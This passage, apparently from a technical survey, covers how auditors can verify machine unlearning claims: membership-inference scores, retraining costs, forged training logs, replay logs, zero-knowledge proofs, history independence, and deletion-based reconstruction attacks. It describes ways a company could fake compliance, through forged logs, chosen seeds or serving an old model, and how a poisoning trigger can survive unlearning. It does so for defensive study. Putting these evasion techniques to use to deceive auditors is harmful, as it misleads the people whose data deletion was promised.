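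The correct score for a fully retrained model is 100 percent, since it never saw the forget set. SMI-M gave scores between 90 and 94 percent. Existing attacks were less consistent. IAM, from *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2024), gave scores between 41 and 89 percent, and an attack based on changes in the model's outputs gave scores as low as 5 percent. A successful attack can therefore be as misleading as a failed one, because it may appear to detect the forget set in a model that never saw it.

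Fine-tuning on the retain set scored between 55 and 69 percent on SMI-M. The ranking is plausible, but interpreting such a score requires at least one retrained model for comparison. The score also depends on a setting called the kernel bandwidth. Reducing it to a quarter of the recommended value lowered one retrained model's score from 90 to 24 percent.

SMI-M can also produce the error that its designers criticise. With the simplest kernel, it compares averages, so the record in the example gets ρ = (4 + 3)/(4 − 1), or about 2.3. The method caps this at 1, which means "completely forgotten". Sun and colleagues point out that values far above 1 can reveal manipulation, so the auditor should check the uncapped value.

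### Identical answers from different weights

All of these attacks can also miss information that a model stores but does not currently use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no score computed from outputs can rule this out. Suppose all the original model's features are added to the hidden layer of a model that passes, and connected to the output by weights of zero. Every output stays the same, and so does every score computed from the outputs, but someone who reads the hidden layer can recover whatever those features contained.

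One proposed test compares each layer of the unlearned model with the same layer in a few retrained models. The auditor trains a small linear classifier on the layer's activations to separate forgotten examples from retained ones. Its accuracy should match that of classifiers trained the same way on the retrained models. That accuracy is usually above chance, because a network can often distinguish a class it wasn't trained on by its similarity to classes it was trained on.

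One experiment used training images poisoned so that a small visual trigger made the classifier give a chosen wrong answer. Editing one layer reduced the trigger's success rate to between 1.5 and 7.8 percent. The trigger was still present in earlier layers, and one to ten further training steps brought it back. An auditor who only queried the edited model would have concluded that the deletion had mostly worked. This matters most when a company's claim covers its stored weights, because an output test then checks only part of the claim.

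### What the retrained models cost

In the experiments by Sarmasarkar and colleagues, one cycle of training and unlearning took 45 to 60 minutes on a mid-range graphics processor, and the whole study took about two weeks on several such processors. The table uses the same time per model for the basic audit and adds a rough estimate for a language model with 7 billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens. Training the language model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or 8.4 × 10²² in total, which is about 58,000 hours on a processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The prices assume two dollars per hour.

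| Models of each kind | Highest ε the audit can show | Small image classifier, one processor | Language model with 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 15–20 hours | $2.3 million |
| 100 | 3.5 | 6–8 days | $23 million |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 2–3 months | $230 million |

These figures include both the unlearned and the retrained models. If the claim covers the randomness of training, each unlearned model has to start from a newly trained original, so it takes as much compute as a retrained one. The leading language models are far larger, so even the first row is infeasible for them.

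A narrower claim can take much less computation to test. If the company says its guarantee holds for every choice of initial weights and shuffling order, and training is otherwise deterministic, the auditor can train one original model and one retrained model from the same starting point and run the noisy unlearning step 1,000 times from each. In the image experiments, unlearning took 50 passes over the data after 400 passes of training, so this would need roughly 200 processor-hours instead of nearly 2,000. The test covers only one starting point and one forget set, but a single counterexample would refute a claim about all of them.

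Most audits of language models only score the models' answers. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) measures how much a model's answers overlap with the forgotten text, before and after further attempts to extract it. These attempts recovered a noticeable amount on RWKU, a benchmark about facts that models learned in pretraining, but made little difference on TOFU, which uses invented authors. Retraining a reference model for TOFU takes little compute, since the auditor only has to repeat the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model for five passes over 4,000 questions of about 100 tokens each takes about four minutes on the processor assumed above, and 200 such models take about 13 hours. But the contrast with RWKU suggests that success on TOFU is weak evidence of success on data from pretraining.

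Auditors can also repeat pretraining at a small scale, with models of perhaps 100 million weights. If a method fails there, the company can no longer claim that it works for models in general. A pass is weaker evidence, because larger models memorise more of their training text. Yu and colleagues also found that the effect of training order varied between models, with no clear trend by size.

The remaining option is to test the large model itself with planted records. Before training, the company generates 1,000 artificial records in the same format, tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it, and later unlearns the ones it included. The auditor ranks all 1,000 by the probability the final model gives them to guess which ones were included. Since the included and excluded records differ only by chance, the auditor doesn't need shadow models, and 600 correct guesses would be about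 as damaging as in the earlier example. The test costs almost nothing if the company plants the records in a training run it was going to do anyway. But artificial records may be easier or harder to unlearn than a patient's blog, and the auditor has to trust that the company unlearned them by the same method it uses for real requests.

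## Auditing the training process instead of the finished model

Suppose a company gives an outside auditor one finished model and says the model has unlearned a patient's record. The auditor can't afford to repeat the training, so can't use tests that compare collections of models. The auditor can examine only the model and whatever the company can show about how it was trained.

### The same weights from two datasets

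Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that the weights alone can't show whether a record has been unlearned, because training with or without it can produce the same weights. Suppose each training step in the one-weight model moves w halfway towards the average of a batch of two examples. The batches (1, 9) and (4, 6) both average 5, so they have the same effect on w. If the company trained on the first batch and the owner of 9 asks for deletion, the company can leave w unchanged and say that training on 4 and 6 would have given the same value.

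Training logs have a similar weakness. Jia and colleagues proposed a "proof of learning", a log of the checkpoints, batches and settings of a training run. A verifier repeats the logged steps and accepts each one if the recomputed weights are close enough to the next checkpoint. This works against someone who has stolen a finished model and would have to invent the whole run. But a company that wants to avoid unlearning already has a genuine log. It only has to replace the batches that contained the deleted record with others that give nearly the same updates. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only at the level of algorithms, and that in an audit a company can support only the claim that it ran a particular algorithm.

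Forging a log now looks harder than it did then. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) reports that existing forgeries leave errors that are often several orders of magnitude larger than the normal differences between repeated runs, so a verifier with a strict tolerance would notice them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) analyses how many data points could imitate a given update within a tolerance ε, and also finds limits on forging. But the weights still can't always show whose data was used, because if two patients have identical records, replacing one with the other in a batch leaves no error.

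Thudi and colleagues consider a definition of unlearning ill formed if a company can do nothing and still claim to have unlearned. Cohen and colleagues disagree, reasoning that if one person has almost no influence on a result, the company has nothing to remove. Ginart and colleagues' clustering method already works this way, since it leaves the centres alone when a deletion would not have changed them.

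Cohen and colleagues are right that a definition based on distributions makes sense, which is one of the two questions in dispute. Nobody can tell from a single throw whether a die is fair, but "fair" still has a precise meaning. Showing that some retraining run could have produced the weights meets only the weak standard that Cao and Yang used for clustering. History independence also requires unlearning to produce each possible set of weights with the same probability as retraining. In the one-weight example, doing nothing always leaves w unchanged, while retraining reaches that value only when it draws 4 and 6 together or an equivalent batch.

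Thudi and colleagues point out that a developer could adjust the probability of sampling each sequence of batches so that the checkpoints have the same distribution with and without the record. But this changes the reference procedure, and a company that has named uniform shuffling as its reference can't switch to a sampling scheme that depends on the deleted record.

Thudi and colleagues are right that one model isn't enough to verify a company's claim to have deleted a record. Suppose 30 percent of models that still depend on the record complete a certain sentence from it, compared with 2 percent of retrained models. An auditor who starts with even odds and sees the model complete the sentence should be 94 percent sure that the company skipped the deletion. If the model doesn't complete it, the probability falls only to 42 percent. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) notes that even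 a company that retrains from scratch can't demonstrate to an outside observer that it did, and so argues that unlearning systems must be designed to produce evidence.

### Comparing the model before and after

An auditor who also has the original model can at least check whether something changed. Outputs are weak evidence of unlearning, because a company can pass checks on them without unlearning anything. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) uses activations instead. Its method doesn't require access to weights, gradients or training logs, but the auditor must run both models in software that exposes their activations.

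1. The auditor runs both models on the forget set and on an equal number of retained examples.
2. For each example, the auditor measures four changes between the models: which units respond most strongly, the direction of the activation vector, which reference examples are its nearest neighbours, and how well it fits among examples with the same label.
3. For each measurement, the auditor subtracts the average change on the retained examples from the average change on the forget set. This removes changes that affected the whole model.
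4. The auditor shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "retained" many times to see how large these differences become by chance, and expresses each real difference in standard deviations.
5. The auditor accepts the claim if the second-largest of the four values exceeds a cutoff taken from the shuffles.

If the four values are 4.0, 2.6, 0.9 and 0.2 and the cutoff is 1.8, the auditor accepts, because the second-largest value, 2.6, is above the cutoff. This rule requires at least two measurements to be above the cutoff, but they can be any two.

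On three image datasets, the verifier was right 98.9 percent of the time when the request was to forget a whole class and 94.9 percent of the time when it was to forget individual examples. These are averages over full retraining, sharded training and four approximate methods. The verifier also rejected at least 92.9 percent of models that had only received more ordinary training, had unlearned other examples, or had trained further on the forget set. The audit took about four seconds on a small image classifier.

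"Right" here means that the verifier accepted a model after someone ran an unlearning method on it, whether or not the result matched retraining. For individual examples, it accepted 96.0 percent of the retrained models and between 93.7 and 95.2 percent of those from each approximate method, so it hardly distinguishes retraining from approximation. When retraining left out only three-quarters of the requested examples, the verifier still accepted 84.2 percent of requests to forget a class and 64.7 percent of requests to forget individual examples. It therefore detects a change aimed at the forget set, but not whether the result matches retraining. It would also tend to reject an honest company whose model needed no change.

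The comparison requires the company to keep the original model, which learned from the deleted data, at least until the audit is over. Zhou and colleagues assume that the activations come from the submitted model, and they leave open whether customers get that model or another one.

### Fixing the data, the code and the random choices

The company has to start recording evidence about the training process before anyone asks for a deletion. First, it commits to its dataset, training code and settings. A commitment is a short string that the company publishes or gives to the auditor. It hides the committed values, but the company can't later pass off different values as the ones it committed to. A simple version is a cryptographic hash of the values together with a random number.

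The company should also commit to the original run's checkpoints by giving the auditor their hashes. A forged retraining log keeps those checkpoints and changes only some batches. Real retraining soon drifts from them, because training magnifies small differences. The auditor would therefore notice if a supposed retraining run reproduced all the original checkpoints.

The company could also exploit the random choices in training. Suppose 1 percent of properly retrained models can still complete a sentence from the deleted record. If the company wants to keep that ability and tries 500 seeds, it has a 99.3 percent chance of finding at least one such model. Every step of the chosen run is correct, but the published model is no longer a random draw from the reference distribution. This search would take too much computation for a large language model, but it would be easy for a small classifier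 or an adapter.

To prevent this, the company can commit to a random string before the auditor announces a second one, then use a hash of the two as the seed. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a verifiable random function, which turns an input and a secret key into a number that looks random, along with a proof that the key's owner computed it correctly. The company has to register the key before it learns the input, or it could search through keys instead of seeds. It then can't choose its own batches. With 10,000 retained examples there are about 50 million possible pairs, so a company that needs the batch (4, 6) at a particular step is very unlikely to get it.

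Random batches don't help if the dataset contains a near-copy of the deleted record. Wang and colleagues would have the company prove how similar each example's update is to the deleted record's, and flag examples above a threshold. A flag is not evidence of cheating, because a near-copy is a violation only if the company planted it. If it came from another patient, it belongs in the retain set, and the reference model learns from it too.

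In sharded training, a public seed could reveal which shard each record is in, and Gupta and colleagues' attack shows how people who choose their deletions can exploit that knowledge. The company should therefore commit to the seed without publishing it. It should also say whether it will reuse the seed or draw a new one when retraining, since this determines which version of the adaptive game its claim refers to.

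### Replaying a logged run

An auditor could rerun the training with the same data, code and seed, and compare the weights bit by bit. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) built a system that can replay the further training of language models in this way. It logs which examples were in each small batch, the random seed, the learning rate and the optimizer step. After a deletion request, the company replaces the deleted examples with dummy text that contributes nothing to the loss, goes back to a checkpoint from before the first of them appeared, and replays the rest of the run.

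In every test, the replay exactly matched a separately executed reference run, including the optimizer's internal state. This state matters because two models with identical weights can diverge in further training if their optimizers store information from different past gradients.

| Model | Examples deleted | Original run | Replay | Size of the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million weights | Random 5% | 370 s | 311 s | 1.3 MB |
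| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | Random 5% | 3,183 s | 3,136 s | 4.1 MB |
| Llama, about 1 billion weights | 400 of 4,000 | 1,723 s | 1,715 s | 1.0 MB |

The log is tiny compared with the checkpoints, each of which takes up 11 gigabytes for the larger Pythia model. But replaying saves little time over repeating the whole run when many examples are deleted or the run makes several passes over the data. If m deleted examples appear at random positions in a single pass, the company has to replay about m/(m + 1) of the run on average, even with a checkpoint at every step. That is half the run for one example and 95 percent for twenty. In a run with five passes, every example first appears in the first pass, so deleting even one means replaying about 90 percent of the run on average. Replaying takes less time if the deleted examples all came late in the run, when it covered only 41 percent of the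 smaller Pythia model's training steps.

Exact replay does not guarantee history independence. In the model with one weight, suppose each example in a batch pulls w a quarter of the way towards itself and the pulls add up. The company trained on the batches (1, 9) and (3, 5), and must delete 9. Replay that leaves 9's place empty uses (1, –) and (3, 5), which takes w from 0 to 0.25 and then to 2.125. An ordinary run on the remaining examples in the same order uses (1, 3) and (5), which takes w from 0 to 1 and then to 2. Shuffling doesn't remove the difference, because an ordinary run always has its short batch at the end.

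The replayed weights therefore depend on the deleted record's position but not on what it contained. They match the weights from a reference procedure that counts the gaps left by deletion as part of the dataset's contents, as happens when records are time-stamped, but not the weights from one that treats the dataset as a plain set. Abdullah X states that these are different targets. On the smaller Pythia model, repacking the remaining examples into full batches gave different weights in all four deletion tests.

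The two runs also shared most of their code, so a bug in the shared part could have gone unnoticed. Each comparison used a single graphics processor with fixed software, and an auditor with different hardware might not get the same bits unless both sides use something like the RepOps library, which fixes the order of operations. The auditor should also hold the hashes of the log, since a company that controls both the log and its hashes can change them together.

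An auditor could save money by using the original log to find the steps that contained the deleted record, and checking only what the company put in their place. This is far better than checking steps at random. Suppose a run has 30,000 steps and the record appeared in three of them. If the company faked only those three, checking 100 random steps would catch it about 1 percent of the time.

Exact deletion may also be hard to detect from a model's behaviour. In the Llama test, Abdullah X compared a score on the 400 deleted questions before and after the replay. The two distributions were almost the same, with a maximum gap of 0.015 between their cumulative curves. Abdullah X draws no conclusion about forgetting, because the experiment lacked a matching retrained model. But the replay was exact, and an auditor looking for a change in behaviour would have found very little.

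### Proving the run without revealing the data

Replay requires the company to show the auditor its data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by convincing a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2025) uses a related tool, a SNARK, which is a short proof that someone ran a given program correctly on inputs they know. Most SNARKs, including the one in this paper, can also be zero-knowledge.

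They reject three simpler schemes first. Showing users the weights and the data fails because of Thudi and colleagues' argument. Proving that the company ran the unlearning algorithm once is not enough, because it may have lied about the original training. Even if the company proves every training and unlearning step separately, it can still delete a record in one round and quietly add it back in the next.

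In their protocol, the company and its users first agree on three deterministic functions for initialising the model, training it on new records and unlearning old ones. The random seed is one of the public settings. The company keeps two lists of hashes, one of the current training records and one of every record it has ever deleted. Each round works as follows.

1. Users ask the company to add or delete records.
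2. The company updates the model by running either the training function or the unlearning function.
3. It publishes four hashes, one each for the model, the algorithm's stored state, the list of current records and the list of deleted records.
4. It proves that it ran the agreed function on the committed inputs, that it removed nothing from the list of deleted records, and that the two lists have no record in common.
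5. It shows each person who requested a deletion that their record is on the deleted list. Since the lists don't overlap, the record can't be in the training data.

Eisenhofer and colleagues define security through a game in which the company is the adversary. The company wins if all its proofs pass and a record deleted in round k is back in the training data in a later round. The protocol is secure if no efficient adversary can win with more than negligible probability. Because the company shows only hashes of its datasets, the definition needs a way to establish what they contain. It uses an extractor, a hypothetical program that can recover the datasets from any adversary that produces valid proofs.

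The game doesn't test whether the unlearning function removes a record's influence. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave that to the agreement on the three functions. They apply the protocol to retraining and to two approximate methods, one that subtracts the updates the company recorded for the deleted examples and one that uses a form of gradient ascent. A valid proof for gradient ascent shows that the company ran it, but earlier sections showed that gradient ascent may move the model away from the retrained one. The auditor still needs a theorem that connects the unlearning function to the reference procedure.

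The experiments used 100 training examples with ten features each and three passes over the data, on a server with two processors.

| What the company proves | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Training a linear regression | 4 min 32 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Deleting 10 examples by retraining | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Deleting them by subtracting recorded updates | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
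| Deleting them by gradient ascent | 53 s | 20 s |
| Training a network with two hidden units | 9 min 50 s | 3 min 34 s |
| Training a network with four hidden units | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

The largest network has fewer than 50 weights, and its proof takes almost five seconds per example per pass. If proving time keeps growing in proportion to the amount of data, as it did for linear regression, one pass over 60,000 examples would take more than three days. A different version of the proof system needs eight minutes of preparation. It then cuts the time to verify a linear regression to under a second but raises the proving time to about 34 minutes.

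For the proof, Eisenhofer and colleagues also convert all numbers to a fixed precision and replace the network's activation function with a cubic polynomial, because proof systems handle additions and multiplications best. This removes rounding differences between machines, but the reference procedure has to use the same arithmetic.

Wang and colleagues avoid rebuilding the proof's program after each deletion. The company commits to the dataset once, along with a list of bits b₁, …, b_N, where b_i is 1 if record i is still in use. It multiplies each record's contribution to the gradient by its bit and divides the total by the number of ones. To delete a record, the company changes that record's bit to 0. It combines each new list with the previous one using a logical AND, so a 0 can never change back to 1. The list is hidden, so outsiders can't learn which records the company deleted or how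 many. *ZK-APEX* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to approximate unlearning for personalised models.

Trusted hardware is an alternative to these proofs. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner can't interfere with, and can sign a statement about what they ran. Eisenhofer and colleagues say that such a signature could replace the SNARK in their protocol, and that Weng and colleagues have already built a version for sharded training. The auditor then has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Other concerns are limited memory, poor support for graphics processors, and attacks that extract secrets from side effects such as timing.

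A company could also leave the training to someone else. In *TrustErase* (2026), a central authority trains the model, distributes secret settings to the companies that run it, and certifies that they use the right ones after a deletion. This is much simpler than proving every training step, but the whole guarantee depends on the authority.

### When the log breaks history independence

These methods all keep records of past operations, which may make a system fail history independence even if its model alone would pass. Suppose one company has only ever stored record a, while another stored a and b and then deleted b. History independence requires their systems to look the same now. Under the protocol of Eisenhofer and colleagues, the first company's list of deleted records is empty and the second's contains a hash of b. Anyone who reads the list can tell the companies apart with certainty,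 so no (ε, δ) guarantee with δ below 1 can hold for the whole state.

A system that refuses to re-add a deleted record b must behave differently depending on whether someone deleted b in the past, so its state must depend on the past. The guarantee against re-adding a record therefore conflicts with history independence of the whole state, unless someone outside the system keeps track of deletions. A better-designed list inside the system would not remove the conflict.

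The hashes can reveal more than the fact of a deletion. If a record is just a nine-digit patient number, a computer that tries a million hashes per second can test all billion possibilities in about 17 minutes. Eisenhofer and colleagues note that their hashes hide the data only if the set of possible records is large enough. Wang and colleagues object that the public list also shows the number of deleted records and their positions.

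Their own method may have a worse problem. The company proves every later retraining run against the original commitment, which still covers the deleted records. Opening a commitment normally requires all the committed values, so the company would apparently have to retain each deleted record to continue proving that it no longer uses it.

A stronger kind of commitment, called perfectly hiding, helps with some of this. Its published string has the same distribution whatever the committed values are, so a company could keep a fixed-length string without violating history independence if it deleted the random number needed to open it. But it couldn't then use the commitment in later proofs unless someone else kept that number. The company should also publish new commitments on a fixed schedule, such as monthly, because commitments that appear only after deletions reveal when the deletions happened.

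Encrypting the log does not help if the company holds the key. Cohen and colleagues found a related loophole in an earlier definition of deletion by Garg and colleagues, which let a system reread its random bits without storing them. The system could use those bits as a key to encrypt its data, and so meet the definition without deleting anything. Cohen and colleagues therefore count any randomness that a system will reuse as part of its state. If the auditor holds the key instead of the company, the encrypted log looks random to a thief who breaks into the company. However, ordinary encryption protects only against observers with limited computing power. (ε, δ)-indistinguishability does not assume that limit, so a claim of history independence that relies on encryption would have to add it.

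The simplest remedy is for the auditor to hold the log. The company's systems can then be history independent, but the company and the auditor together are not. A thief or a court might also get the log from the auditor. Several auditors could each hold a share of the log that is useless without the other shares.

A company can also narrow its claim. It might say that its weights, checkpoints and training database are history independent, but that it separately keeps a list of random markers for 90 days to show how many deletions it has processed. This resembles the intermediate forms of history independence that Bajaj and colleagues define. The company has to disclose this exception and not count the list as part of the logical state.

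Abdullah X suggests replacing the identifiers in replay logs with codes computed from a secret key, because an identifier that contains a name may conflict with a deletion policy. Destroying the key would make the codes hard to trace back to people, but the log would still show how many examples the company deleted and where they had been. Even destroying the log would not remove every trace of the deletions in that system, because the empty places also affect the weights.

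### Copies and models outside the audit

A proof that a company trained one model without a record doesn't show that it has no other copy of the record. Abdullah X's replay removes deleted examples from the data it uses, but not from backups, caches or old checkpoints. Eisenhofer and colleagues say that a proof of secure erasure would complement their protocol, but that providing one is itself a difficult problem. Wang and colleagues consider it impossible to stop a company with direct access to the data from secretly passing it on. An auditor can search the systems that the company discloses, but no calculation can rule out copies on systems it hasn't disclosed.

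The company could prove that it retrained a model and still serve the old one. Requiring a proof that each answer came from the committed weights would prevent this. The auditor could instead query the public service without warning and compare its answers with those of the committed model, which would take less work but cover only the questions the auditor asks.

A company could also create a fake user and add deleted data again under that user's identifier, as Eisenhofer and colleagues describe in a 2022 version of their paper. The protocol accepts the new record because it has a different hash. A public log of all additions might reveal the match, but an honest person could have the same data, and the researchers leave the problem open. Paraphrases and synthetic questions based on a deleted document are even harder to detect, because their text differs from the original even if the identifier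 is ignored.

Finally, the evidence covers only what happened after the first commitment. Abdullah X's experiments started from Pythia and Llama models that other organisations had already trained on large collections of text, so the replay can't remove anything those models had learned earlier from the same text.

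## What matching a retrained model does and does not protect

Suppose a company passes the whole audit. Its reference procedure leaves out the deleted record, its method provably matches that procedure, and the auditor has confirmed from its logs that it ran the method. The auditor can then conclude that the company's current system reveals no more about the record than a system that never contained it. But this conclusion doesn't cover what people who may have kept the previous model can learn by comparing it with the current one.

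### Comparing results before and after a deletion

A hospital publishes the average length of stay of its four patients, who stayed for 1, 2, 3 and 10 days. The average is 4. The fourth patient asks for deletion, and the hospital publishes the average for the other three, which is 2. Anyone who saw both figures can work out that the deleted stay was 4·4 − 3·2 = 10 days. In general, if n values have the average a, and the average is a′ after one deletion, the deleted value is

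x = n·a − (n − 1)·a′.

The hospital handled the deletion correctly. The second average is exactly what it would have published if the fourth patient had never come, and someone who sees only that figure learns nothing about the patient. But the deletion exposed the record to anyone who saw both averages, because the first alone was compatible with many different lengths of stay. This exposure isn't a failure under the adaptive game, since the earlier outputs appear on both sides of its comparison.

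The attack depends on precise figures. With 1,000 patients and averages rounded to two decimal places, the result could be wrong by up to 10 days.

Like marginal retroactivity, the definition in *Forget Unlearning* constrains each output separately, which isn't enough. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. A system first publishes a random string of bits, such as 0110. When someone deletes the record 1010, the system flips the bits of the string wherever the record has a 1 and publishes the result, 1100. Anyone who compares the two strings can recover the deleted record, because they differ exactly where it has a 1.

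Cohen, Kohen and colleagues consider this risk acceptable for people who know about it when they ask for deletion. Their main concern is the people who don't ask for deletion.

### Deletions that expose other people

Suppose a system publishes the median of its data, taking the lower of the two middle values when the number of values is even. The data are ten 0s, twelve 1s and one patient's value w, which lies between 0 and 1. The median of these 23 values is the twelfth, which is 1. If someone who contributed a 1 has it deleted, the median of the remaining 22 is the eleventh, which is w, so that person's request reveals the patient's exact value.

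Clustering can leak in a similar way. Suppose k-means has sorted the values 0, 7, 10 and 16 into the groups {0, 7} and {10, 16}, with centres 3.5 and 13. The owner of 16 has it deleted. Retraining from any two of the remaining points now gives the groups {0} and {7, 10}. An observer who knows that the left group shrank from two members to one can calculate the value that left it from the group's old and new centres, as 2·3.5 − 1·0 = 7. In simulations with larger datasets, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues gave an attacker control of a random share of the points. By deleting them one at a time, the attacker identified several points that belonged to others. The attacker saw only the centres and inferred the group sizes from them.

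Exact medians and centres reveal a lot about the data even without deletions, so one could blame the choice of statistic. The paper's main theorem avoids this objection by using a task that is safe to perform once.

In a simpler version of the attack, each record is a code from 1 to n. The system counts the copies of each code and reports approximately how many of these counts leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Adding or removing one record changes the answer by at most 1, so a little noise makes a single report differentially private. The attacker owns 3n copies of every code. Other people's records contain about half of the codes, once each.

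1. The attacker chooses some codes, say 5, 8 and 9, and deletes two copies of each.
2. Each chosen code now has 3n − 2 copies, or 3n − 1 if someone else's record contains it. The remainder is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second.
3. The remainder for every other code is 0 or 1. The system's report is therefore approximately the number of chosen codes that occur in other people's records.
4. The attacker deletes a third copy of each chosen code, which resets the remainders, and starts again with a different choice.

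Dwork and Yekhanin showed earlier that n well-chosen counts of this kind are enough to reconstruct nearly all the records, unless the errors are at least on the order of √n. But this attacker owns about 3n² records, far more than everyone else combined.

The final version needs far fewer records. The task contains a fixed list of n counting questions, and the number of blank records in the dataset determines which batch of t questions the system must answer. The attacker owns only blank records. Deleting 3k of them moves the system to the next batch, where k is large enough for noise to hide any single blank record. The attacker therefore needs 3kn/t blank records to get answers to the whole list. Since t can be almost as large as n, this number can grow arbitrarily slowly as the dataset grows.

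According to the theorem, an algorithm can perform this task once with differential privacy, but any algorithm that stays accurate after each deletion lets the attacker reconstruct almost all of the remaining data. The number of deletions is small only relative to the dataset, since it has to grow faster than log(1/δ)/ε², which is about 1,150 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

The theorem shows that equivalence to retraining can't rule out deletions exposing the people whose data remains, because a perfectly retrained system has the same problem. An auditor who wants to protect those people has to check a separate requirement. The task is artificial, though, and the theorem doesn't show that deletions from an image classifier or a language model would expose anyone.

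Cohen, Kohen and colleagues propose one, which they call undeleted safety. It requires that someone who knows the first output and the values of the deleted records can simulate all later outputs without further access to the data. The hospital's average meets this condition, since anyone who knows the first average, the number of patients and the deleted stay can compute the second average. The exact median doesn't meet it, because w can't be computed from the first median and the deleted 1. By design, the definition doesn't cover what the first output reveals or what happens to the deleted records themselves.

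A company that uses the models computed from sums that Cao and Yang described can add noise to each sum once, publish the noisy sums, and then subtract each deleted person's exact contribution. The original noise still protects the remaining people, and the error doesn't grow with the number of deletions. If people choose their deletion requests in advance, each noisy sum also has the same distribution as a freshly computed one, so this method satisfies both requirements. However, anyone who compares the sums before and after a deletion learns the deleted person's contribution.

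### Requiring privacy as well as retroactivity

To protect both deleted and remaining people, Kaplan and colleagues require a system to be retroactive and to provide differential privacy for the whole series of answers. The privacy requirement means that adding or removing any single operation must leave the joint distribution of all the answers nearly unchanged, in the (ε, δ) sense. A person whose record is added and later deleted accounts for two operations, so the ε for that person is about twice as large.

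Requiring privacy always reduces accuracy, but requiring only retroactivity does not, since the system can recompute every answer from the current data. Kaplan and colleagues ask whether requiring both reduces accuracy more than requiring privacy alone.

For counts and other sums, they don't. The construction is the existing tree mechanism of Dwork and colleagues. Suppose a hospital publishes its number of patients in each of eight rounds. The mechanism divides the rounds into blocks of one, two, four and eight, and permanently assigns each block one random noise value. Each published count is the current number of patients plus the noise for the blocks that exactly cover the rounds so far. In round 7, these are blocks 1–4, 5–6 and 7.

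If a patient joins in round 5, every count from then on rises by one. Each answer from round 5 onwards includes the noise of exactly one block that contains round 5, and there are only four such blocks. Lowering the noise by one in each of those four blocks would cancel the patient's effect on every answer, so the noise has to hide only four changes, however many answers the patient affects. If the patient leaves later, the same argument applies to the round in which they leave. For T rounds, with m = log₂T + 1 and a privacy loss of ε₀ for each block, the total loss is at most 2mε₀.

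With 1,024 rounds, m is 11. A total ε of 1 then requires noise with a standard deviation of about 31 in each block, which adds up to at most about 103 in each answer. Under the simplest way of adding up privacy losses, drawing fresh noise for every answer would require a standard deviation of about 1,450.

The mechanism is retroactive because, after a deletion, it computes the count from the current data and adds noise that depends only on the round number, not on past operations. The mechanism's error grows like (log T)^(3/2), which is also the best possible for private counting without retroactivity. Kaplan and colleagues show that an existing private method for k-means clustering is already retroactive. That method updates noisy counts and sums for regions fixed in advance, then computes the centres from them.

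The combination can require more noise when a private method relies on tracking the past to add less. Suppose the hospital reports how many different diagnoses its current patients have. One patient can make a diagnosis enter and leave the count many times. A method by Jain and colleagues tracks how often this happens and adds little noise if it is rare. A retroactive system can't do this, because it would have to keep a record of activity that later deletions erased.

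Kaplan and colleagues turn this into a proof.

1. The distribution of a retroactive system's answer in any round depends only on the surviving items and their time stamps.
2. Any such collection of items could also have resulted from additions alone.
3. If the system is accurate whenever people only add items, it must therefore be equally accurate for every history.
4. No private system can be that accurate for every history. For some histories, its error is at least of the order of T^(1/4).

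Therefore, even if nobody ever deletes anything, a private and retroactive system has an error of at least that order, whereas the error of Jain and colleagues' method grows only like a power of log T. This difference may not matter in practice, because if the unknown constants equal 1, T^(1/4) exceeds (ln T)³ only after about 10²⁰ rounds. The theorem also does not show whether retroactivity increases the worst-case error, since privacy alone already forces a worst-case error of order T^(1/4).

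Like retroactivity alone, the combined definition doesn't cover stored data. The tree mechanism needs the exact data to compute each answer, so an auditor still has to check the company's storage.

### Deletion-as-control

In their 2023 work on history independence, Cohen and colleagues propose a different approach, called deletion-as-control. A company may use Alice's data freely until she asks for deletion. After that, her data may affect the company's system only through what other people have already done with it. They define this requirement by comparing two executions.

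In the real execution, the company interacts with Alice and with everyone else until it has processed Alice's deletion request. The company uses random bits R and ends in a state s. In the ideal execution, Alice doesn't exist, and the company receives exactly the messages that everyone else sent in the real one. A simulator sees those messages, R and s, and chooses the company's random bits R′ for this run. The company satisfies (ε, δ)-deletion-as-control if some simulator achieves the following, whatever Alice and the others do.

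- R′ is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from ordinary random bits.
- The ideal execution ends in the same state s, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The company must be able to explain its current state with a plausible set of random choices, without mentioning Alice. Suppose Alice writes a post on a public bulletin board and Bob copies it into his own post. When Alice deletes her account, the board must remove her post and everything else that depends on her alone. Bob's copy may stay, since his message is part of both the real execution and the hypothetical one without Alice.

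Deletion-as-control is less strict than an earlier definition by Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan and stricter than a later one by Godin and Lamontagne. The earlier definition also required that what everyone else saw be the same as if Alice had never existed. No bulletin board can satisfy that, because other people read her posts. The later definition let the company keep any information that other people had already seen, so a board could keep Alice's post forever once someone had read it.

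Cohen and colleagues prove that a system with (ε, δ)-adaptive history independence also satisfies (ε, δ)-deletion-as-control if its data type supports logical deletion. The adversary in the adaptive game can play both Alice and everyone else. After Alice's deletion, it submits everyone else's requests as the second sequence. This sequence is logically equivalent to the full one because deletion cancels everything Alice did. Adaptive history independence then guarantees that the requests and the state look nearly the same in both runs. A further lemma uses this closeness to choose R′.

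Perfect retraining therefore satisfies deletion-as-control, and, as Cohen, Kohen and colleagues point out, so do systems that are open to their attacks.

### When everyone asks for deletion

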